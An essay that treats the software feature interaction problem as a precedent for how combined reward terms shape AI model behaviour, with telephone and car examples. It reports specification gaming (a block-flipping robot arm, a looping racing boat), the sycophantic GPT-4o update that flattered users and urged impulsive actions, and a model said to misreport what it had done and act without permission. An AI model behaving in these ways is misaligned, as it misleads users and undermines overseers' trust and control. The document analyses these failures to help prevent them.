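# The Software Feature Interaction Problem as a Precedent for Combining Reward Terms

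## Telephone features, car features and reward terms

In software engineering, a feature is a unit of functionality added to a working system, such as call forwarding on a telephone line or cruise control in a car. Developers usually build and test each feature on its own. A feature interaction is behaviour that appears when features run together and breaks something that at least one of them ensured when run alone. (Statisticians use the phrase differently, for the joint effect of a model's input variables.) Telephone engineers took up the problem in the early 1990s, and it has since appeared in cars, home automation and website plugins. AI developers seem to face a similar problem. They often train a model on a reward with several scored components, called reward terms. Even if each term is sensible alone, the trained model may behave in a way that nobody wanted.

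### Two features and one busy line

The standard example is a telephone subscriber who has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy. When a second call arrives during a conversation, call waiting sounds a beep so that the subscriber can put the first caller on hold and answer, while call forwarding on busy sends the new call to another number. The exchange can do only one of these. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature interaction*, a review of the field's first decade, pointed out that either choice compromises one of the features and disappoints the subscriber. This conflict occurs even though neither feature has a bug. Without a rule for the case, the outcome may depend on which piece of software responds to the call first.

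That conflict can be seen by looking at a single line, but one involving three people is harder to detect. Subscriber A has originating call screening, which blocks outgoing calls to numbers on a list, and C is on A's list. Subscriber B forwards calls to C when busy. If A calls B while B is busy, the network connects A to C, which A's screening should have prevented. If the network refuses to forward the call, B's forwarding fails instead. Testing A's and B's lines separately would not reveal the conflict. Calder and colleagues noted that such cases are hard to detect partly because the features may become active at different stages of a call and in different parts of the network.

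The way telephone companies built their services made the problem worse. They added features over many years, and usually a different group of developers wrote each one. Ten features make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and the stages of a call and the number of subscribers on it add further scenarios. Calder and colleagues concluded that there were too many scenarios for manual inspection or simple testing. By the early 1990s the features also ran on equipment from many manufacturers, across several operators' networks. Deregulation then let outside companies sell services on those networks. Competing companies have good reason to keep the workings of their services private, so the information needed to check for interactions was often unavailable. Because new services kept arriving, Calder and colleagues thought it would become impossible even to know which ones existed.

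Researchers held the first Feature Interaction Workshop in St. Petersburg, Florida, in 1992 and met again every one to three years through the following decade. They worked on predicting which scenarios could produce an interaction, detecting the interactions that do occur, and resolving them. Ten years in, Calder and colleagues gave the pessimistic view that the problem was still unresolved, but said the true picture was more complex. Researchers understood the problem far better than before. However, most had tested their methods on interactions they already knew about, and companies disclosed so little about their own practice that outsiders could hardly judge which research they had adopted.

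### Features that meet outside the software

Telephone features interact inside a network, where an engineer can in principle list the messages that pass between them. Car features also interact through the physical world. Calder and colleagues retold an often-cited case in which a thief unlocks all the doors of a parked car by hitting its front. One feature keeps the doors locked against intruders. Another unlocks them when it detects an impact, so that after an accident passengers can escape and paramedics can reach them.

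Features often interact through a single physical quantity. Cruise control, emergency braking and a map-based function may each compute a target speed, but the car can travel at only one. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses this example and notes that designers can resolve the conflict with a fixed rule, such as always taking the lowest speed. The paper also describes a case with no such convenient variable, a house in which a heater, a ceiling fan and a motor that opens the windows each have their own controller. Warm air from the heater moves past the fan and out of the window, even though the controllers exchange no messages. To specify what each device does to the room's temperature, an engineer would need to know the aerodynamics and layout of the house and what the other two devices were doing. The paper quotes the requirements engineering researcher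 Michael Jackson's remark that "the physical world has no compositionality," meaning that separate descriptions of the parts do not add up to a description of the whole.

A car maker has an advantage over a telephone operator because it chooses the whole set of features and can analyse them together before it sells the car. Calder and colleagues doubted that this advantage would last, since they expected cars to connect to the internet, where outside services could affect the cars' controls.

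### Learned components without specifications

Kästner and colleagues told these stories to make an argument about systems that combine several machine-learned models. The argument starts with specifications, which state which outputs are correct for which inputs. Engineers can normally split a large program into parts because each part has one. For example, a program might compute taxes in three steps: income, deductions, and the text of the return. If the return is wrong, an engineer can check each step against its specification and find the faulty one. Repairing that step can never make the whole program less correct, though it may expose other existing faults.

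Learned models have no specification of this kind. Developers often use machine learning because nobody can write down what a correct output is, and they judge the model by how often it does well enough. Kästner and colleagues illustrated the consequences with an image-captioning system that Besmira Nushi and colleagues had studied in 2017. One model detects objects in a photograph, a second writes 500 plausible sentences using the names of those objects, and a third picks the sentence that best fits the picture. For one photograph, the system produced a caption about a blender sitting on a cake, although the picture contained no blender. The detector had reported a blender with low confidence, the language model had written an odd sentence about it, and the ranker had chosen that sentence, so the error could not be clearly attributed to any one model.

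The system captioned another photograph as a teddy bear on top of a computer, though the picture contained no computer. Correcting the detector's output by hand, by removing the computer and giving every real object full confidence, made the caption worse, because it now included a person the detector had never reported.

Ordinary software also has weak or missing specifications, so Kästner and colleagues did not conclude that machine learning had created a wholly new problem. Feature interactions occur when engineers divide a system into parts that are not independent. People who combine models could therefore borrow methods from people who combine features. They could test the assembled system as well as its parts, write whatever partial specifications they can, keep components apart where possible, and build in default rules for the remaining conflicts. Kästner and colleagues expected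 more from the design measures than from better specifications, because a learned model is hard to specify even loosely. Their essay works from examples and reports no experiment, and they called the parallels a starting point.

They did not discuss reward terms. Their components are finished models that pass outputs to one another while the system runs, whereas a reward term affects the model earlier, during training. Applying their argument to reward terms is therefore an inference, and judging it requires knowing how training with rewards works.

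### Rewards and their sum

In reinforcement learning, a system tries an action, a scoring procedure gives the result a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The trained system's way of choosing actions is called its policy. For a chatbot, an action is a written response to a prompt, and developers shape these responses indirectly by choosing what to score.

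An agent may follow its reward in a way its designers did not intend. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) described a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raises the bottom face and is easier than lifting the block and placing it. This is reward misspecification, in which the policy that scores best is not the one the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues added that a strong training algorithm may find such a loophole when a weak one may never do so, so the wording of the reward matters more as algorithms improve.

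Another of their examples involves an added reward term. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, the intended goal was to finish the race as quickly as possible. To encourage progress, the developers also rewarded the boat for hitting green blocks along the course. The boat learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The bonus is a reasonable guide for a boat already heading to the finish line, but adding it changed which policy scored best.

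Chatbot developers usually have many things to reward at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the questions that its reward signals must cover: whether answers are correct and helpful, whether they are safe, whether they follow the company's written principles for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. Training needs a single number for each response, so the developers have to combine the terms into a composite reward. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

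R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the score that one term gives to a response, and each w is a weight that sets how much that term counts.

An invented example shows how a sum of reward terms can go wrong even when no single added term is at fault. Suppose a model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The original term, correctness, gives the frank answer 0.80 and the flattering answer 0.60. Two teams each propose a new term, one for user approval and one for warmth of tone. Each new term gives the frank answer 0.50 and the flattering answer 0.62, and all weights are 1.

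| Terms in the sum | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Correctness and approval | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Correctness and warmth | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| All three | 1.80 | 1.84 |

Each team tests its own term and finds that the frank answer still scores higher than the flattering one. With both terms in place, the flattering answer scores higher, even though nobody has changed the correctness term or its weight. The correctness term gives the frank answer a lead of 0.20, which is large enough to outweigh either added term alone but not both together.

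Combining reward terms resembles the car whose features each compute a target speed, because separately designed parts jointly determine one number. The organisational setting is also similar, since one company chooses the whole set of terms and can test it before release. But a telephone company can switch off call forwarding and restore the old behaviour the same day, whereas a reward term cannot be switched off in the finished model because training has already shaped the policy. A telephone exchange must also either forward a call or not, while a weighted sum trades one term against another by degrees, so a conflict may appear as a gradual drift in tone rather than an obvious failure.

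### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of this sort in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was markedly more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for instance through flattery that pleases the person judging an answer without improving it. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for the New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the chatbot told a user who had mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential.

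OpenAI builds updates in a way that a telephone engineer would recognize. Staff test many small changes to the training process independently, combine them into one model, and then evaluate that model for launch. The April candidates included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. The feedback change was a new reward term computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The rationale was sound, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

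In what it called an "early assessment," OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial but "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined." It published no weights. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported a simpler finding from inside the company, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The two accounts are compatible but support different readings. If the thumbs term alone would have produced the flattery, the incident was an ordinary misspecification, with one term set too high. If the term did harm only alongside the memory and data changes, the incident was an interaction that also involved changes other than reward terms. Ablation, which here means retraining the model with one change left out at a time and measuring sycophancy in each version, could show which reading is right, but OpenAI's account describes no such runs. The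 fact that every change had looked good individually does little to settle the question, because the company had no launch test for sycophancy and a change that encouraged it could still have looked good.

Unlike the telephone vendors, OpenAI tested the combination before release. Its standard test sets, including those for behaviour, gave generally good results. So did the A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users who received the new model with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the test preferred the responses of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

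OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off", but that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in hands-on testing. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, gave the newspaper a more definite account, saying the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By either account, experts had raised at least a vague objection, but the numbers were favourable and OpenAI launched the model. The A/B test was poorly suited to settling the disagreement because it measured whether users liked the model, which is close to what the new reward term measured. A model that had learned to please users could be expected to do well on it.

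By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions included with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The restored model, GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI described it as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GG was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly complained about "the last couple of" updates, but the company kept GG because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. So the April combination probably worsened an existing tendency rather than creating it. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating.

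OpenAI's explanation shifted a little within the week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, issued just after the rollback, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. The fuller account of 2 May put more emphasis on the combination of changes and on the review. In it, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before general release. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good.

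In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra on such grounds, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report. The model had improved on laziness, the tendency to give up on a task too early, but it had become worse at telling users truthfully what it had and had not done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and having it persist when it meets friction. These two requirements plainly conflicted, but the article does not cover how OpenAI trained the model, so it does not show whether separate reward terms for persistence and restraint conflicted too.

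## Deciding what counts as an interaction

Blaming an interaction for bad behaviour means claiming that each part works properly on its own and that the problem comes from combining them. A developer who gets this wrong may fix the wrong thing, for example by lowering the weight of one reward term when another was badly written. Feature interaction researchers have a standard way of stating the claim so that someone can check it.

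### The standard definition

Calder and colleagues give the definition in logical notation. F₁ ⊨ φ₁ means that feature F₁ satisfies requirement φ₁, and F₁ ⊕ F₂ is the system with both features. The two features interact if

F₁ ⊨ φ₁ and F₂ ⊨ φ₂, but not F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂.

In words, each feature meets its own requirement when it runs without the other, but the combined system fails at least one of the two. In the call screening case, φ₁ is that A's line never connects to a number on A's list, and φ₂ is that calls to B reach C whenever B is busy. If C is on A's list and A calls B while B is busy, the network can't meet both requirements.

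*Feature-Aware Verification* (Apel, Speidel and colleagues, 2011) applies the definition to any number of features by requiring the assembled program to meet the requirement of every feature in it. Its example is an e-mail program with an encryption feature and a forwarding feature. One computer sends an encrypted message to a second, which automatically forwards it to a third. If the second computer lacks the third's encryption key, it forwards the message as plain text. This breaks the encryption feature's requirement that a message encrypted at the start never travels unencrypted. The requirement does not mention forwarding, so whoever wrote it did not need to anticipate that feature. Using requirements like this, which don't refer to other features, Apel and colleagues detected all the documented interactions they were looking for in the program and one undocumented interaction.

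If the correctness term requires the model to answer frankly, the earlier example of frank and flattering answers fits this wider definition, because the model fails to meet that requirement only when all three terms are present.

A failed requirement counts as an interaction only if the parts themselves were sound. Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *WIFI*, a set of workshop slides on what a feature interaction is. Their small program compares the edges of a graph, and in one combination of features it compiles but fails its test. The cause is an ordinary mistake in the base code, so they do not count the failure as an interaction.

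Whether something counts as an interaction also depends on which requirements someone has written down. Calder and colleagues compared checking against requirements with looking only for generic symptoms, such as features that block each other (deadlock) or a system that could do two different things in the same situation. They thought the generic approach might be better at finding interactions nobody had predicted. It is probably less useful for a trained model, since a sycophantic chatbot does not freeze or crash. Reward designers therefore depend heavily on stated requirements and on tests for them. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, but none of the company's launch tests tracked it.

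### From features to reward terms

The obvious translation puts training in the place of running a feature. This step is an inference from the telephone definition, not a definition that reward designers already use. Let π(r) be the policy that training produces from a reward r. Two reward terms, r₁ and r₂, interact if

π(r₁) ⊨ φ₁ and π(r₂) ⊨ φ₂, but not π(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂.

Two reward terms interact if a policy trained on either term alone meets that term's requirement, but a policy trained on the composite reward fails to meet at least one of the two requirements.

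The requirement for a reward term has to state what is good enough, for instance that the answer is right and includes the steps a reader needs to check it. It cannot simply be "scores as high as possible on this term", because a model trained for correctness and brevity will usually give up a little of one for the other, as its developers intended when they added the second term. If every such trade counted as a failure, the word "interaction" would be useless because it would apply to almost every composite reward.

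For a learned policy, "satisfies" must also be a matter of degree, and the acceptable degree varies. Kästner and colleagues noted that developers would be happy with 30% correct answers on some hard problems, while on others 99% is acceptable but not impressive. A usable requirement would therefore set a rate, such as passing close to a person in fewer than one delivery in a thousand. Developers would also have to decide how much the rate must change before they count it as a failure, because two training runs on the same reward may differ by chance.

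### Interactions that somebody wanted

Some interactions are intentional. In *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (AT&T, 1999), Zave defined feature interaction more broadly, as any case where one feature modifies or influences another. She complained that most of the literature assumed all interactions were bad.

Her main example concerns features that handle a busy line, for instance by forwarding the call or offering voice mail. Each has an action, a condition, and a priority. When the conditions for two features hold at once, the system applies only the one with the higher priority. The other feature's description, read alone, still requires its action. By the standard definition that feature has failed, though the designers wanted this result. The priority rule also lets them add a new busy-line feature without editing the old ones. Otherwise, they would have to change an old feature's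 condition from "E₁" to "E₁ and not E₂", where E₂ is the new feature's condition.

That edit suggests that developers can keep wanted interactions out of the count by writing exceptions into the requirements. Suppose a chatbot has one reward term for helpfulness and another for safety, and it refuses to explain how to make a poison. The refusal violates the requirement "answers every request" but not "answers every request that the safety rules allow". If developers settle such exceptions before they look at the results, only the interactions they did not want will count under the definition.

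They cannot settle all of them, because what people want depends on the circumstances. In another of Zave's examples, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, a call to Alice should go on to Carol's phone, where Bob is. If Bob is on holiday and Alice is borrowing his office, the call should not go on to Carol, because she is Bob's secretary and would receive Alice's calls. The features and their settings are the same in both cases. Bredereke (1995) accepted a similar limit in *Formal Criteria for Feature Interactions in Telecommunications Systems*. His mechanical check marks every spot where an interaction could occur, but a person must then examine each one.

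### A delivery robot in two buildings

An invented example shows how a composite reward can pass this definition in one place and fail it in another. A delivery robot scores 10 points minus the number of minutes it takes, and loses w points each time it passes close to a person. If it takes t minutes and makes c close passes, its reward is

R = 10 − t − wc.

The designers have two requirements: the robot must arrive within 10 minutes, and it must make no close pass. They train it in one building and then use it in another. Each building has two routes.

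| Building | Route A | Route B | A scores higher if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 minutes, no close pass: 6 | 2 minutes, two close passes: 8 − 2w | w > 1 |
| New | 9 minutes, no close pass: 1 | 3 minutes, one close pass: 7 − w | w > 6 |

Suppose the designers choose w = 4. In the training building, route A scores 6 and route B scores 0, so the robot learns to take A and meets both requirements. Any other weight above 1 would have produced the same behaviour, so this success is almost no evidence that 4 is high enough elsewhere. In the new building, route A scores 1 and route B scores 3, so the robot takes B and passes close to someone, although it could have reached its destination by A in 9 minutes without a close pass.

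Each term works when used alone. A robot rewarded only for speed takes route B in both buildings and arrives on time. A robot penalized only for close passes takes route A if it has to pick one of the two routes. With both terms and w = 4, the robot meets both requirements in the training building but fails one in the new building. So two terms with fixed weights may interact in one environment and not in another.

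With weight w, the robot prefers a shortcut only if it saves more than w minutes per close pass. Route B saves 2/2 = 1 minute per close pass in the training building and 6/1 = 6 in the new one, so a weight of 4 favours route A in the first and route B in the second. By choosing 4, the designers assumed, perhaps without noticing, that no shortcut would save more than four minutes per close pass. Kästner and colleagues blamed wrong assumptions about the environment for most of the interactions that designers should have foreseen. Similarly, Hoover and Rochefort, cited by Calder and colleagues, considered initial "accidental" correctness a major cause of feature interactions. The robot's good behaviour in the training building was accidental in this sense, because it depended on the shortcut there saving so little time per close pass.

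The example assumes that the robot still picks the highest-scoring route in the new building, as it would if it planned with the reward or trained further there. A robot that had learned a habit of keeping to empty corridors might take route A despite the low weight. Another might have learned a habit that fails for reasons unrelated to the weights. Bad behaviour in a new place therefore does not prove that the reward terms interacted.

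The standard definition counts both the close pass and the call-screening case as interactions because it attaches each requirement to the feature or term that was meant to secure it. Someone could object that the speed term alone explains the close pass, since a robot trained only for speed makes it too. Garvin and Cohen's stricter definition, which *Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (2022) adapts, covers only faults that necessarily arise from the interplay of several features, and this gives the objection some support. But the same objection would apply to call screening, since forwarding alone also connects A to C. That connection is a problem only once A has bought a feature that is supposed to prevent it.

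### True and avoidable conflicts

The robot's failure in the new building was avoidable, because route A met both requirements. Suppose instead that route A, the only route without a close pass, takes 14 minutes, while route B takes 3 minutes with one close pass. Route A then scores −4 and route B scores 7 − w, so the robot makes a close pass if the weight w is below 11 and delivers late if it is above 11. This is a true conflict because no available behaviour meets both requirements, and the weight only determines which one the robot fails to meet.

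A better weight is enough to resolve the avoidable conflict, and w = 10 works in every building that has a route meeting both requirements. Such a route takes at most 10 minutes and scores at least 0, while any route with a close pass scores less than 0. The designers can work this out in advance because the time limit caps how many points a shortcut can gain. They would find it much harder to work out the most points of user approval a flattering answer could gain over a frank one.

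Requirements engineers have studied true conflicts that arise only in some circumstances. *ACoRe* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard example of a mine pump controller. Its goals are to switch the pump off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion, and on when the water is high, to prevent a flood. These goals conflict only when there is methane and the water is high at the same time, and the controller must then fail one of them.

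Carvalho and colleagues call such a circumstance a boundary condition if the goals cannot all hold when it occurs, dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable again, and the condition is more than a restatement that the goals fail. For the robot, the boundary condition is that every route without a close pass takes more than 10 minutes. A designer can state this before training anything, and can then ask how many buildings it applies to.

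Some definitions count only true conflicts as interactions. *Feature Specification and Refinement with State Transition Diagrams* (Klein, Prehofer and Rumpe, 2014) treats a feature as an addition that settles behaviour the existing system left open. Two features conflict if each can be added separately but no single system can incorporate both. If the robot's two requirements are treated as features, they don't conflict in the new building, because a robot that takes route A satisfies both. This definition is too narrow for someone combining rewards, since the robot still passed close to a person.

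The distinction is useful mainly because the repairs differ. Kästner and colleagues described two blog plugins, one that replaces a weather code and one that replaces a smiley. The two codes share characters, so if the smiley plugin runs first, it can mangle the weather code. Running the weather plugin first solves the problem without reducing what either plugin does. The conflict was therefore avoidable, and reweighting the robot's reward terms is a similar repair.

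To resolve a true conflict, someone has to change a requirement. In the mine, engineers could require the pump to run only when the water is high and there is no methane, or they could let high water override the methane rule. Klein and colleagues warned that such a change removes a guarantee that other parts of the system may rely on, so those parts have to change too. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) proposes relaxing the requirements by an amount that depends on the situation, so that both features keep part of their function. Engineers can also use priorities or fixed constraints. All of these options involve choosing what matters more, a choice that training on a weighted sum would otherwise make without anyone discussing it.

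### A feature acts and a reward term scores

The main weakness of the translation is that a feature has behaviour of its own and a reward term does not. Call forwarding is a program that an engineer can run or read to see what it does with a call. A reward term scores behaviour, and a training algorithm (the optimiser) searches for behaviour that scores highly. What "the term alone" does therefore depends on the algorithm, the starting model and the training situations. If two behaviours score equally, the term does not determine which of them the policy will show.

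This makes the first half of the definition awkward. The robot that only loses points for close passes took route A because it had to pick a route. If it may also stand still, it can score a perfect zero by never leaving, which meets the requirement of no close pass but is useless. Similarly, a brevity term alone may reward an empty answer, and a safety term alone may reward refusing everything. Other useful terms would fail their requirements alone, though nobody meant to use them alone.

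Telephone features offer a way out, because they do not really run alone either. Zave described a system as B + F₁ + F₂ and so on, where B is a base such as the ordinary telephone service. A reward can have a base too. Call it r₀: for the robot it might be a bonus for reaching the destination, and for a chatbot the main reward that developers were using before they proposed the new terms. The repaired definition is that r₁ and r₂ interact if

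π(r₀ + w₁r₁) ⊨ φ₁ and π(r₀ + w₂r₂) ⊨ φ₂, but not π(r₀ + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂,

with the same training procedure and the same environment each time. A robot with a large enough bonus for arriving no longer gains by standing still. This version also resembles what OpenAI does when it tests changes independently before combining them.

The second half of the definition has a different difficulty. When an exchange runs two features, both programs are still present, and an engineer can trace which one handled the call. A policy trained on a composite reward does not contain the two policies that separate training would produce. Suppose a building has a 9-minute route with no close pass, a 2-minute route with three, and a 4-minute route with one. A robot trained for speed takes the 2-minute route, and a robot trained to reach its destination without close passes takes the 9-minute route. With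 both terms and w = 4, the three routes score 1, −4 and 2, so the robot takes the 4-minute route, which neither single-term robot would choose. Studying those two robots would not reveal this unless someone also calculated the combined scores.

Unlike a telephone feature, an optimiser also searches. Call forwarding defeats A's screening only when B happens to be busy and to forward calls to C. But if a shortcut earns points, a training algorithm will tend to find it, and may settle on passing people just outside the distance at which the sensor registers a close pass. A combination of reward terms that looks safe after a short training run may fail after a longer one, so the repaired definition has to hold the training procedure fixed.

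Some feature researchers have tried to define interactions without referring to behaviour. In what Calder and colleagues call the properties-only approach, each feature is a set of logical statements, and an interaction is a contradiction between them. Klein and colleagues likewise regarded a feature as a proposition about what a component does. This looks closer to a reward term, but it would miss the robot's failure. "Arrive within 10 minutes" and "make no close pass" do not contradict each other in the new building, because route A satisfies both. The failure came from how the weighted sum ranked the two routes, and a list of requirements contains no ranking.

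So the standard definition still works as a test of results, because a developer can observe trained policies to check whether the parts met their requirements and whether the whole does. But whether two terms interact now also depends on the base reward, the weights, the training procedure and the environment. The test also takes a lot of compute, since applying the repaired definition literally to a single pair of reward terms requires three training runs.

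## Screening pairs of reward terms before training

A developer with 12 reward terms has 66 pairs to check, 220 triples, and 4,096 subsets, counting the empty one. Training one model for each term and one for each pair, each time added to the base reward, would take 78 runs. The triples would take another 220. Few developers of large models could afford that many runs, so they need a way to decide before training which combinations to test.

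Telephone engineers also had too many combinations of features to analyze each one closely. They often used filtering, a quick first pass that discards the combinations unlikely to interact and leaves the rest for detailed analysis.

### Filtering telephone services

A review by Calder and colleagues listed 18 lines of work that applied software engineering techniques to feature interaction. The 18 had little in common, but seven included a filter. Calder and colleagues concluded that filtering was the preferred framework, though the evidence was thin, since only two of the seven had reached industrial scale. Many researchers had also come to accept that automated methods were useful only for directing a thorough manual analysis.

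A filter needs a short description of each feature, written without reference to the others. The description can cover what the feature reads (whether the line is busy), what it changes (where the call goes), what it assumes about the rest of the system, and what it competes for. The engineer then makes a table with a row and a column for each feature, marks the cells where two descriptions overlap, and passes on the marked pairs. In an early version from the research arm of the Dutch operator PTT, *A practical approach to service interactions*, Kuisch, Janmaat and colleagues (1993) described each feature with a template and flagged two features if they took control during overlapping stages of a call or had data dependencies.

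Screening for only one kind of overlap is not enough. Keck and Kuehn (1998), in *The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications systems*, surveyed a decade of work and found that interactions had sources as different as conflicting requirements and contention for a resource. Because of this variety, they thought no single approach could cope with the problem.

In P509, a two-year project that began in 1995, eight European operators tried to make filtering a routine business process. Kolberg and Magill (2002), in *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, describe its four steps, in which staff update the service descriptions and choose which services to analyse, filter the combinations, examine the remaining ones in detail, and look for solutions to any problems. Kimbler, Capellmann and Velthuijsen (1998), in *Comprehensive approach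 to service interaction handling*, explain that the project moved this work from the people who create services to new roles responsible for integrating them. An AI company following this example would give the table to whoever combines the reward terms, not to the teams that propose them. The operators assessed their methods in a large case study, but it included no working services or field trials.

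Kolberg and Magill's filter describes each service by the person who triggers it and by the connection before and after. Call forwarding, triggered by B, turns "A to B" into "A to C". Outgoing call screening, triggered by A, turns "A to B" into "A to an announcement". A program then tries every way of matching the people in one description to those in the other, and applies six rules to each match. One rule flags a pair if the first service diverts a call onto a connection that the second would block. When C takes B's place in the screening description, forwarding produces "A to C", the connection that screening replaces with an announcement. The program therefore catches the call-screening conflict without any information about what is on A's screening list.

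Kolberg and Magill ran the program on 12 common services, which gave 66 pairs and 1,026 arrangements. It flagged 95 arrangements (about 9%). They found no interactions among the arrangements it discarded, and all the flagged ones were problematic in some way, though often only for some users. For example, a caller whose call is forwarded may hear a voicemail greeting from someone they never rang, which some people would expect and others would find odd.

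The descriptions deliberately left out a great deal. They ignored time and treated a screening service as if it blocked every call. Simplifying in this direction produces false alarms, which take some analysis to rule out later. Wrongly discarding a pair is worse, because nobody will look at that pair again.

The figure of 9% makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The called party triggers ten of the 12 services, all on the same kind of incoming call, and one of the six rules flags any two services that respond to the same event. So the program must have flagged all 45 pairs among those ten, about two thirds of the 66 possible pairs. It saved work mainly by narrowing down the situations to examine within a pair, and it ruled out few pairs entirely. Kolberg and Magill also tested it on well-known services and conceded that three of the rules might look tailored to two of those services.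 They had not yet extended it to groups of three services.

### The detection contests

Researchers also compared their detection tools in two contests. In the first, in 1998, entrants had to use automated tools to find the pairwise interactions in the requirements of a set of telephone features, as *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000) explains. Six entered, according to *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000). They had five months to analyse ten features, then about two weeks to analyse two more.

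*Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking* (du Bousquet, 1999) describes the winning tool, which came from Grenoble. Du Bousquet's team wrote each feature's requirements as properties that a program could check. The tool then generated random sequences of user actions, such as lifting the receiver or dialling, and reported any sequence that broke a property. It covered 78 configurations of one or two features and reported 83 interactions. About three quarters of these were on the organisers' own list of valid interactions, and the organisers rejected 14. The tool missed 19 interactions on the list, or more than a fifth of it.

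Most of these errors came from the properties, not the search. One feature, Teen Line, restricts outgoing calls during homework hours unless someone enters a code. The team inferred that the subscriber should not be charged for any calls in those hours, so the tool raised an alarm when call forwarding added a charge. The organisers had not intended the feature to guarantee that. The misses had a similar cause. Hanging up ends a call for most features, but with call waiting it may be only a step in the conversation. The informal descriptions did not specify when a call was over, so nobody wrote a property about it.

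du Bousquet and Gaudoin (2005), in *Telephony feature validation against eventuality properties and interaction detection*, later analysed a more awkward case. Caller A has a feature that rings back when a busy line becomes free, and B has one that returns calls which arrived while B was busy. As soon as both lines are free, each feature rings its own subscriber. Each then finds the other line busy, and neither call goes through. The team's property concerned what should happen once A and B were connected. They never were connected, so nothing ever violated the property. Reward designers can fall into the same trap: a term that penalises false citations gives a perfect score to an answer with no citations.

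The Second Feature Interaction Contest, in 2000, encouraged entrants to look for interactions among three features as well as two. Its organisers judged tools by how many of the features they could describe and how many valid interactions they found. Neither criterion penalised false alarms. Calder and colleagues credited the two contests with finding unexpected interactions, which is some evidence that the methods could find interactions that weren't already known.

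### Four reward terms on paper

The filtering procedure does not require running the features, so a developer can try it on reward terms before training. This use is an inference from the telephone work, and the entries below are illustrative judgements, not measurements. The columns need some adapting because a reward term encourages behaviour rather than routing calls. That behaviour uses up something limited, such as the length of the answer, the computing time, or the user's patience. Each term is also a stand-in for something its designers want, and it works only if some assumption holds.

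| Term | Behaviour it scores | Shared budget | Good proxy as long as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The final answer matches a reference | Length and computing time, for working and checks | The reference is right and lucky guesses are rare |
| Brevity | The answer has few words | Length | The words that disappear are padding |
| User approval | Users give a thumbs-up | Length and the user's patience | Users can tell a good answer from a pleasing one |
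| Safety | The answer would not help anyone do harm | Length, for warnings | The scorer can recognise a dangerous request |

A reward with four terms has six pairs to check. For each pair, the developer asks whether the two terms draw on the same limited resource, and whether behaviour that scores well on either term would undermine the other's assumption or requirement.

| Pair | Overlap | Where to look |
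|---|---|---|
| Correctness and brevity | Working takes words | Problems where the reader needs the steps |
| Correctness and approval | Users may prefer agreement | Prompts in which the user states something false |
| Correctness and safety | A correct answer can be dangerous | Questions about poisons |
| Brevity and approval | Users may mistake length for thoroughness | Questions that need one sentence |
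| Brevity and safety | Warnings take words | Questions about medicines |
| Approval and safety | Refusals disappoint users | Repeated requests after a refusal |

Every pair overlaps, so the table doesn't rule any out. Kolberg and Magill got roughly the same result when judged by pairs, and the useful output here, as in their work, is a list of situations to examine. Two of the six pairs need less attention than the rest. Developers can settle the conflict between correctness and safety in advance by writing the exception into the requirement. A clash between brevity and approval would usually make an answer somewhat too long or too short, which is annoying but rarely serious.

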